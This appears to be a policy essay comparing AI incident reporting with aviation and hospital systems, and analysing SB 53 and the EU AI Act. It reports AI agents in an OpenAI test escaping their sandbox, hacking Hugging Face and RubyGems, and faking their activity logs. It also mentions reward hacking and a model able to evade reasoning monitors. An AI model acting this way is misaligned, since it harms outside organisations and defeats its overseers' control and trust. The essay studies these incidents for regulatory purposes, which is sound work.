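Removing names also protects identities better in a large group. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but perhaps three companies are above California's computing threshold. A reader who knew which models had come out that month could often guess which developer an anonymous report described. California's aggregated summaries will reduce that risk, but they will also omit the detail that would let another developer look for the same fault.

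Radar lets aviation investigators check how much goes unreported, and the NTSB used it to compare the reports near Washington with the traffic there. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Nobody can make such an estimate for AI incidents, because the best records of what a model did are usually the developer's own logs. An outside victim may notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, but a model that evades its controls inside the company may leave no trace outside those logs.

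Aircraft change slowly as well. Airlines have flown versions of the 737 since the 1960s, so a lesson about that plane can stay useful for decades. The NTSB's Washington investigation took a year, and in that time an AI developer might replace its leading model more than once. Some lessons would still apply, since developers reuse training methods and test environments, and reward hacking has persisted through several generations of models. A report that explains why a failure happened will therefore stay useful longer than one that only names the model and the date.

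Finally, aviation accidents often closely repeat earlier events. The United crew nearly hit the same mountain as TWA 514, the 2013 near miss happened where the two aircraft later collided, and the Lion Air jet had the same fault on consecutive flights. In each case, a single well-understood report could have shown exactly what to fix. Frontier AI has no comparable history of disasters, so nobody knows how closely its first disaster would resemble the incidents developers are reporting now.

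## What hospital incident reporting achieved and missed

Medicine began copying aviation's reporting systems about 25 years ago, and researchers have since measured how much hospital reporting systems miss. In the United States the main impetus was *To Err Is Human* (1999), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government. The report estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 hospital patients a year, and argued that hospitals can fix safety problems only if the people giving care identify and describe them.

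The Institute wanted states to require reports of deaths and serious injuries, and wanted voluntary systems to collect reports of milder events. By October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia had mandatory systems. Most covered a short list of events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

Congress dealt with the fear of lawsuits in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act lets a hospital send reports to a Patient Safety Organization, which pools them with reports from other hospitals and sends back analysis and advice. This material is privileged, so a patient who sues the hospital generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so the basic facts stay available. The act also leaves the hospital liable, whereas NASA's system spares a pilot the penalty.

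England collected millions of reports in a single national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, before the health service replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events.

### Comparing reports with medical records

To find out what a reporting system misses, someone has to look for harm without relying on the reports. The inspector general of the US health department did this for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes the method:

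1. The office drew a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008.
2. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians examined the suspicious cases. They found 302 harm events, ranging from temporary injuries that needed treatment to deaths.
3. The office asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 of them.

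The reporting systems had captured 40 of the 293 events, or 14 percent, and only two of the 18 that caused permanent disability or death. Administrators said that in most of the missed cases, staff probably hadn't seen the event as something to report. Staff tended to look for a visible mistake, and they had become used to common complications. They reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. The true rate may have been somewhat higher, because hospitals were searching for reports that were about two years old.

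*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) made a similar comparison at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programs. Reviewers scanned each patient's chart for a "trigger", such as an abrupt order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. If they found one, they investigated whether care had harmed the patient, and a physician checked the result. In 795 charts from October 2004, this method found 354 adverse events. Software that searched the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and the voluntary reporting systems found four. Three hospitals can't represent the whole country, but I expect hospitals with strong safety programs to report more than most.

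The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025. The 2018 figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reports | Incident reports and other surveillance |
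| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Hospitals captured 35 percent of the 2018 patient harm events and missed 49 percent, and the status of the other 16 percent was unclear. The rise from 14 percent in the earlier study is probably weak evidence that staff became more willing to report, because hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, which the earlier study didn't count. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, many hospitals still defined harm narrowly.

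Legal duties to report didn't close the gap. State laws required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events from 2008, and the hospitals reported three. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* found that hospitals had mostly failed to notice the events. That doesn't explain the later sample, because HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) looked only at the 94 events that hospitals had already captured. State law required them to report eight of these, and they reported one. Two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. These are small numbers, and confusion about the criteria was probably part of the reason hospitals didn't report. OIG left out reports to Patient Safety Organizations because the 2005 act makes them privileged, so the privilege also makes it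 harder for the government to find out how well the system works.

Enforcement was weak too. In 2012 the accreditors who inspect hospitals told the inspector general that they didn't normally check how a hospital collected its reports. The 2025 study recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm and learn from it. The inspector general's office closed that recommendation four months later, though Medicare hadn't carried it out.

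Over the same decade, the share of hospitalized Medicare patients who suffered harm fell from 27 percent to 25 percent. Reporting may have prevented injuries that would otherwise have raised the figure, but it didn't make hospitals much safer on its own.

### "We collect too much and do too little"

The inspector general wants hospitals to capture more kinds of harm, but Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has advised England's health service on safety, thinks they already put too much effort into collecting reports. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that medicine misunderstood the airline reporting systems it copied. Airlines had spent decades investigating accidents before they set up those systems, so even a brief and often inaccurate report could prompt an investigation by people who knew how to do one. Health services built similar databases and forms but lacked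 experienced investigators to follow up the reports.

Hospital reporting systems also asked for reports of too many kinds of incident. England's definition covered any unintended incident that led or could have led to harm, and falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents that Macrae cites. Kaveh Shojania, a physician who edited a leading journal on patient safety, said in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011) that there is almost no point in reporting individual falls. Falls are common, doctors know the main risk factors, and no single remedy works well. A hospital would learn more from a short checklist for each fall, covering factors such as sedatives and lighting, and could reserve its investigators for rare events such as an operation on the wrong leg.

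Shojania also said that harm has little to do with how much people can learn from an incident. They may learn more from a near miss that exposes a weak safeguard than from an injury with a familiar cause. California's AI law, by contrast, requires harm in three of its four categories of reportable incident.

Hospitals can fix only a limited number of problems at once. Robert Wachter, who conducted the interview, said that his own hospital received 15,000 reports a year. Shojania doubted that a whole hospital would take on even 40 serious problems a year. Even 40 would mean one major fix for every 375 reports. NASA issues roughly one alert for every 440, so a low ratio isn't a failure in itself. But NASA's analysts read every report within days. In hospitals, Shojania said, weeks or months often passed before a serious report reached the right person, and by then the witnesses had forgotten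 the details.

Staff who never hear what happened to their reports eventually stop sending them. Many also have to report to their own managers, who may filter out bad news or use it to discipline someone. Shojania praised Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which thank staff who report and ask for their comments on the analysis.

Macrae's argument explains why England would learn very little from another hundred thousand reports of falls. It doesn't justify American hospitals missing 16 of the 18 worst events in the 2008 sample, because those are the kind of event Macrae most wants reported.

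### Why counts of reports are not rates

The number of reports equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year has 1,000 harmful events, and staff report 10 percent of them. The next year, reports rise by 30 percent. At least three explanations fit:

| | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
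| More harm, same candor | 1,300 | 10% | 130 |
| Same harm, more candor | 1,000 | 13% | 130 |
| Less harm, much more candor | 650 | 20% | 130 |

Dividing reports by admissions doesn't help, because the hospital had 10,000 admissions in every row. The reports can't be interpreted without knowing the share of incidents reported. AI incident reports would have the same problem even if developers disclosed how much people use their models. California could calculate reports per million hours of use, but it still wouldn't know whether a rise came from worse models or more honest companies.

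A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Macrae points out that staff may have grown tired of reporting a problem or stopped noticing it.

The hospital can tell the explanations apart by reviewing a modest random sample of patient records, which doesn't depend on staff reporting incidents. If reviewers read 1,500 records each year, and each patient suffers at most one harmful event, they should find harm in about 10 percent of records in the first year and in 13, 10 or 6.5 percent in the second, depending on which explanation is right. The gap between 10 and 13 percent is about 2.6 times its standard error, and the gap between 10 and 6.5 percent is about 3.5 times, so chance would rarely produce either.

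### Hazards that someone could remove

Reporting worked better when it identified a specific hazard and somebody had the power to remove it. American hospitals used to keep concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, on ordinary wards, where staff sometimes mistook it for a harmless solution. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, issued a warning after reviewing ten deaths involving the drug. It later required hospitals to take such concentrates off the wards, which prevented mix-ups there without relying on staff to be more careful.

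Macrae's example of good learning is a 2008 English alert about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply for dialysis patients, but he gives no figures for the injuries it prevented. Shojania thinks pooling reports across hospitals is most useful for faulty equipment. One hospital can't redesign an infusion pump, but a group of hospitals whose pumps have the same fault can press the manufacturer to do it.

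### Admitting mistakes in Michigan

The University of Michigan Health System went further and told patients about its errors. Before 2001, it typically handed compensation claims to defense lawyers. In July 2001, it began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. When it found none, it explained why and defended itself vigorously. By February 2003, it had linked these investigations to its safety work.

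*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. The first two rows below compare the period before July 2001 with the period after February 2003. The other rows compare the periods before and after July 2001.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
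| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Incident reports from the health system's staff and others rose almost sixfold, from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. The increase more likely reflects much greater candor than greater harm, since claims were falling at the same time.

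The claims figures don't prove that disclosure caused the drop. The study had no comparison group, Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were declining across the state in the later years of the study. The health system's forecasting model had predicted a stable claims rate, and the actual rate was more than 25 percent lower. This is weak evidence that disclosure reduced claims, because a model built on earlier years could easily miss a change in the wider trend.

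Michigan was also an unusual place to try this. The health system employed nearly all its doctors, had its own insurance company, and usually settled in its own name, so the program rarely put individual doctors into the national malpractice database. The fall in paid claims is hard to interpret because it could mean that fewer patients were injured, or that some injured patients accepted an apology and went without money.

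A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar program with others that didn't. Liability trends didn't worsen at any adopting hospital, and trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) say in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* that they found three serious flaws in the study's statistics.

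The studies give fair evidence that a hospital can admit mistakes and pay for them without increasing its costs. They give much weaker evidence that patients became safer, and experts told Fierce Healthcare that this link still needed research. Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the Michigan study, and his colleagues argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) that these investigations expose hazards better than traditional ones because they don't wait for litigation, but that hospital leaders must be prepared to act on what they learn. The practice has also been slow to become routine. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that 25 years of experience have shown how hard it is to ensure that harmed patients are consistently told the truth.

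### Which lessons carry over to AI

Michigan's claims figures are weak evidence about AI developers, whose legal exposure is different. Overload is also less of a risk for California's Office of Emergency Services. Because few developers report to it and the definition of an incident is narrow, it is more likely to receive too few reports than 15,000 a year. Overload is a bigger danger inside the companies, where automated monitors can flag far more events than staff can investigate.

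AI developers can fix problems more easily than hospitals because they can correct a model once for all its users, while a hospital often has to change the habits of thousands of people. Some fixes could be as simple as removing potassium chloride from the wards. For example, if models keep misusing internet access during tests, the developer can disconnect the test environment from the internet.

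Chart review is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Developers keep logs of what their models do, and an independent reviewer could search those logs for incidents and compare the results with what the company reported. Triggers for a closer look might include a model switching off a monitoring tool, using a password it wasn't given, or connecting to an unexpected outside server. SB 53 doesn't give outsiders the right to carry out such a review. Illinois's audits may come closer from 2028, since the auditor will see unredacted documents.

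A random sample alone would not be enough. Chart review works with a few hundred records because hospitals harm at least a quarter of the patients in these studies, whereas serious AI incidents are presumably much rarer. Suppose a developer's models run 10 million sessions in a year, ten of which contain a serious incident. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would find 0.01 incidents on average. If software first screened every session and flagged 80 percent of the serious incidents and 0.1 percent of the harmless sessions, reviewers would still read about 10,000 sessions, but these would contain eight of the ten incidents.

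Nobody would know the 80 percent figure in advance, but reviewers could estimate it by planting staged incidents in the logs and counting how many the software flags. Real incidents might be harder to spot than staged ones.

Logs also have weaknesses that medical charts mostly don't. A chart usually records what happened to the patient, but a log may show only that a model answered a question about a dangerous virus, not what the user did next. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also faked parts of their activity logs, so a review would have to use records that the model can't alter, such as network traffic captured by a separate system. Because logs contain users' private conversations, reviewers would also need confidentiality rules like those that cover medical records.

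## Whether legal definitions of an incident catch the events that matter

Anyone searching a developer's logs for unreported incidents first needs to know which events the law required the company to report. Hospitals missed much of the harm they caused partly because they defined harm narrowly, and the AI laws have a similar weakness. California's reporting duty had been in effect for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

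### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, and it confined them to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might store the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the subject, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. The intrusion also reached accounts on several other online services.

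Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9, and others ran on a more capable internal model.

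The public knew the outline of the attack eight days after it ended. SB 53 would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery to file a confidential report, so in this case the law's weakness did the public little harm. But that was mostly because the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and announced it. After that, OpenAI probably had less to gain from staying silent.

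### California's four categories

SB 53 makes four kinds of "critical safety incident" reportable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the break-in against each.

| Category in SB 53 | Harm it requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them | Death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
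| A catastrophic risk that comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

The weights in the first row are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. If a foreign state stole the weights of a developer's best unreleased model, the developer would have nothing to report under that category until the theft injured someone. The $1 billion figure is also harder to reach than it looks. The California Assembly (2025) noted when the bill was pending that a loss in the value of equity, such as a fall in a victim's share price, doesn't count as property damage.

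Only the deception category could have covered the break-in, and it has three conditions.

The definition requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. In late August outside investigators reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition much easier to meet.

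The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, so it would not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking on set tasks and not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. Under the broader reading, a developer could exempt almost any misbehavior that happened during a test.

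Finally, the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a foreseeable contribution to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in with limited financial cost falls far short of either. Someone in favor of applying the law could argue that the event showed models doing this without instructions, which should raise estimates of what a more capable model might do. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase is "material".

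California officials decided SB 53 didn't apply to the break-in. At the Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings about the faked logs. The Office also told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

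Even the legislature seems to have overlooked the deception category. The California Assembly's paper for the hearing summarizes the duty as covering deaths, bodily injuries and damage above $1 billion, and omits deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

New York and Illinois copied the four categories, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. All three laws also cover only incidents involving a model trained with more computing power than the threshold. Public data doesn't show whether OpenAI used that much to train the internal model that did most of the damage.

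SB 53 requires the Office to set up a reporting mechanism that both developers and members of the public can use. Hugging Face could presumably have filed a report through it, but the same definition of an incident applies, and the victim of an attack can't easily know whether the attacking model deceived its developer.

The state might not have learned much from an OpenAI report either, since SB 53 requires little more than a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what people wanted to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models toward cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

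### Europe's definition

OpenAI did report the break-in to the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the text of the Act may not have required the report, so the report alone doesn't show that Europe has the better definition.

Article 55 requires reports of "serious incidents", which the Act defines as events that directly or indirectly lead to one of four harms:

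- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this list for AI systems, meaning products built for a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never adapted the definition to them. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

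The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. One of their examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. That suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the wording arguably covers what happened at Hugging Face. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains a similar commitment.

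Neither document binds a court. The Commission alone enforces these rules, so its reading matters a great deal in practice, but a developer that wanted to report less could argue that the Act should be read more narrowly. The guidelines don't say what makes a breach "serious". LawAI suggests some signs of seriousness from this case, such as the number of agents and the controls they got around.

Read literally, the Act also applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI said it never intended to release the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to make the whole event reportable, because the definition covers indirect causes and a report that omitted the main attacker would lack the relevant information. If only the internal model had been involved,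 the duty to report would have been much less certain.

OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that this uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation. OpenAI may also have judged the RubyGems attack less serious, or concluded that the models involved weren't on the market.

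RubyGems is stronger evidence of a gap than Hugging Face, because it came first. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents as early as May. If OpenAI understood then that its agents were attacking outside systems, a prompt report could have given regulators roughly two months' warning before the July break-in. We don't know whether regulators would have used that warning, but incident reporting is supposed to catch this kind of precursor, and neither California nor the AI Office received a report that might have prompted questions. Mission Local describes another May incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and the public found out through Reuters.

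### Having to know the danger before reporting it

SB 53's deception category is circular. A developer must report an event only if it decides that the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but the state wants the report because it doesn't yet know how dangerous the event was. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reporting is supposed to produce that knowledge, so the law shouldn't require the developer to have it first.

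Suppose a developer's models escape their test environments 100 times in a year, and ten of the escapes reveal a dangerous new ability. The escapes all look alike at first, so each has a 10 percent chance of being one of the ten. If the law requires a report only when an escape is more likely than not to be dangerous, the developer can honestly file nothing. It could investigate all 100 and identify the ten, but it would then have to report them, which gives it a reason not to investigate very hard. If the law requires a report of every escape, the state receives all 100 reports, including those on the ten dangerous ones.

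California's quarterly summaries create the same incentive, because a developer chooses which assessments of internal use to carry out. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

The harm-based categories avoid the circularity but give officials very little new information. If a model contributes to 50 deaths, officials will usually hear about the deaths without a report from the developer, though they might not know at first that AI was involved.

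How narrow can a definition be before the duty stops being worthwhile? Take the confidential incident report with an invented value of +20 in a future that contains warnings and −1 in any other. Those figures assume that the law catches the warnings. If it catches only a share f of them, the cost stays at 1, and the warning future has probability p, the expected value is

21 × p × f − 1.

To break even, the law has to catch about 12 percent of warnings if p is 40 percent, and about 48 percent if p is 10 percent. A narrow duty would presumably also cost less, but the company would still have to train staff and maintain procedures even if it never filed a report. SB 53's reporting duty is cheap, but under a definition that excludes Hugging Face, it is much less clear that the duty has a positive value on every credible forecast.

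### Reporting what anyone can observe

LawAI has proposed amending SB 53 so that developers would report events they can observe without first judging how dangerous those events are. Four kinds of event would be reportable whether or not they harmed anyone: unauthorized access to unreleased weights, including changing or copying them; a model getting around its developer's controls; an autonomous cyberattack by a model; and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to report a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage if a model materially contributed to it through one of the law's catastrophic risks. The current minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would no longer apply to these reports.

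Clear triggers would also help with enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that nobody can enforce a reporting duty until terms like "critical safety incident" are precisely defined.

The reporting duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. The law would then cover incidents involving dangerous models even if better training methods brought those models below the computing threshold.

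Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents currently faces no deadline. Incidents can go unnoticed until a company searches for them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' infrastructure.

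The table compares how the definitions would treat five events. The entries are inferences from the texts, not rulings.

| Event | SB 53 now | EU Act, text alone | EU Act with guidelines | LawAI's proposal for California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hack an outside company, and nobody is hurt | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| A foreign state copies an unreleased model's weights | No | Probably not | Probably, if the Act covers the model | Yes |
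| A model leaves its test environment but touches nothing outside | Doubtful | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A model helps someone plan a biological attack, and police stop it | No | No | Unclear | If the developer thinks it matters |
| A released chatbot contributes to one user's death | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Near misses are harder to define than attacks. LawAI wants the EU to cover a near miss when it indicates a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses, but that would require the same kind of judgment that makes SB 53's deception category so uncertain. Its proposal for California avoids the problem by requiring developers to report near misses and anything else that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. A company would know what it had to report, but it would be hard to punish for failing to report, since the state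 would have to prove that the company thought an event mattered. Internal messages might sometimes show that, especially if an employee came forward.

### Whether a low bar would flood the state

A broad definition could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with trivial reports, as happened in many hospitals. The Office seems to share this concern, since it has said that not every cybersecurity incident should be reportable. LawAI's proposal is narrower than that, and its new triggers wouldn't require an AI company to tell the state if criminals stole its payroll records.

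But "getting around a developer's controls" could cover a huge number of small events. Suppose each of three developers runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and a model ignores a permission setting in one of every 100,000 sessions. Each developer would have 100 events a day, and the three together would have about 110,000 a year, slightly more than the number of aviation reports NASA received in 2023. California's disaster agency doesn't have NASA's analysts to review that many reports. The law would also need a rule for counting, because the Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, as about 700 (one for each participating agent) or as 17,600 (one for each action).

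A law could deal with most of this by requiring different reports for different events. A developer might file an individual report when a model acts on an outsider's systems without permission or when somebody copies the model's weights, and send a periodic count of smaller violations with a few examples. Newsom's office has referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, which is few enough for a small team to read each report carefully.

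Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a wide definition for short reports, keeping the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. After an urgent incident, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had contained the damage. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a developer doesn't suffer for finding its own problems. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

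How broad the definition should be also changes over time. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them, and new kinds of events to appear. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", but adding a category currently requires a new statute. LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation.

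### California's pending amendments

California Governor Gavin Newsom accepted that the definition was too narrow. His September order, N-9-26, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the AI safety laws, including a new definition of critical safety incidents. The definition would include a range of loss-of-control incidents and cover those that large developers had recently disclosed. This change is aimed at the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, but a definition based on known incidents could easily miss new kinds.

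California published its recommendations on November 18. According to the governor's announcement, they include expanded incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature adopted every recommendation, incident reports would go to a government that could act on them, but the package would no longer be the cheap transparency measure that free-market supporters of SB 53 endorsed.

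The November recommendations are not yet law. On December 1, Newsom said he planned to issue another executive order the following week, which would let agencies begin administrative work on AI bills that the legislature hasn't passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but he did not name the lawmakers. A special session would let new laws take effect immediately, but a new legislature takes office on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely than Newsom to call one. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

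An executive order can prepare agencies for a new definition, but it can't change the one in SB 53. New York's new office will have more flexibility from January 2027 because it can make its own rules, but it will start with the same four categories.

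## Whether mandated safety disclosures carry information

A broader definition of an incident would change what AI companies tell the state in confidence, but not the safety frameworks and release reports they must publish, which critics often dismiss as compliance theater.

One way to test that charge is to ask whether a disclosure would read the same if the developer were careless. If it would, it is empty, and a reader should learn nothing from it. Suppose a reader is 70 percent confident that a developer handles severe risks carefully. With invented figures for how many developers of each kind would publish something, the reader's confidence changes like this:

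| What the developer publishes | Careful developers who would | Careless developers who would | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We rigorously assess severe risks" | 95% | 90% | 71% |
| Results of a named outside test, failures included | 60% | 15% | 90% |
| No such results | 40% | 85% | 52% |

Safety test results carry a lot of information, while a general assurance of safety carries very little because almost any company would give one. Missing test results are also very informative, but only because some developers publish theirs.

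When a careless developer avoids making a claim, it is usually because somebody might check it. A statement that no outsider can verify can still be informative, for instance if it embarrasses the company.

### How a framework loses its content

SB 53 makes a large developer follow "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", as Tyler Johnston put it in Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

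If a company breaks the law by departing from its published safety plan, its lawyers have a reason to remove anything specific from the plan. Suppose a draft promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for 30 days before release. A company that releases a model after 28 days of testing has broken the law. If its lawyers change the sentence to "we may seek outside testing where appropriate", the company can do the same testing without that legal risk.

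Companies also copy one another's disclosures, because borrowing wording takes little effort and a regulator will hesitate to fault one firm for a sentence that its rivals use too. Some copying spreads good practice, since a newcomer may adopt a test it would not have thought of. But once careful and careless developers use the same language, readers can no longer use it to distinguish them.

California could limit this by requiring more detail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make as it implements the law.

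### What an outsider could check in OpenAI's documents

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the California law and as its public summary under Europe's Code of Practice. The table compares passages from it with *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, two OpenAI documents about GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September.

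| Document | Passage | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | OpenAI publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes, by comparing saved copies |
| Framework | Security controls undergo standard outside audits and certification | Mostly, by asking for the auditor's report |
| Framework | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | No, because it complies either way |
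| Framework | It estimates risk with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Barely |
| Framework | It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | No, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| *Path to Astra* | Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Yes, with enough access to the model |
| Safety overview | Astra-class models could evade the monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions | Only with access to that reasoning and the monitors |

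The framework's checkable promises mostly concern procedure, so they would help an outsider find out whether OpenAI follows its procedures, but not whether its decisions about risk are sound. OpenAI describes those decisions as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a careless company could describe its own the same way.

The release documents contain more information. OpenAI had little commercial reason to announce that its new model, Astra, might get around one of the company's main safeguards. The finding came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Even so, a careless developer probably wouldn't have looked for the problem, and might not have published it if they had found it. Little of this disclosure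 can be attributed to SB 53, because OpenAI published system cards long before the law existed.

Astra also shows that a company's control over its own standard can look worse than it turns out to be. In mid-August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, a separate, older safety policy, after Astra came close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Although a company that rewrites its rules as a model nears a threshold could easily be moving that threshold, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, the first time it had given any model that rating. It said the rating required stronger safeguards.

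### The Midas Project's allegations

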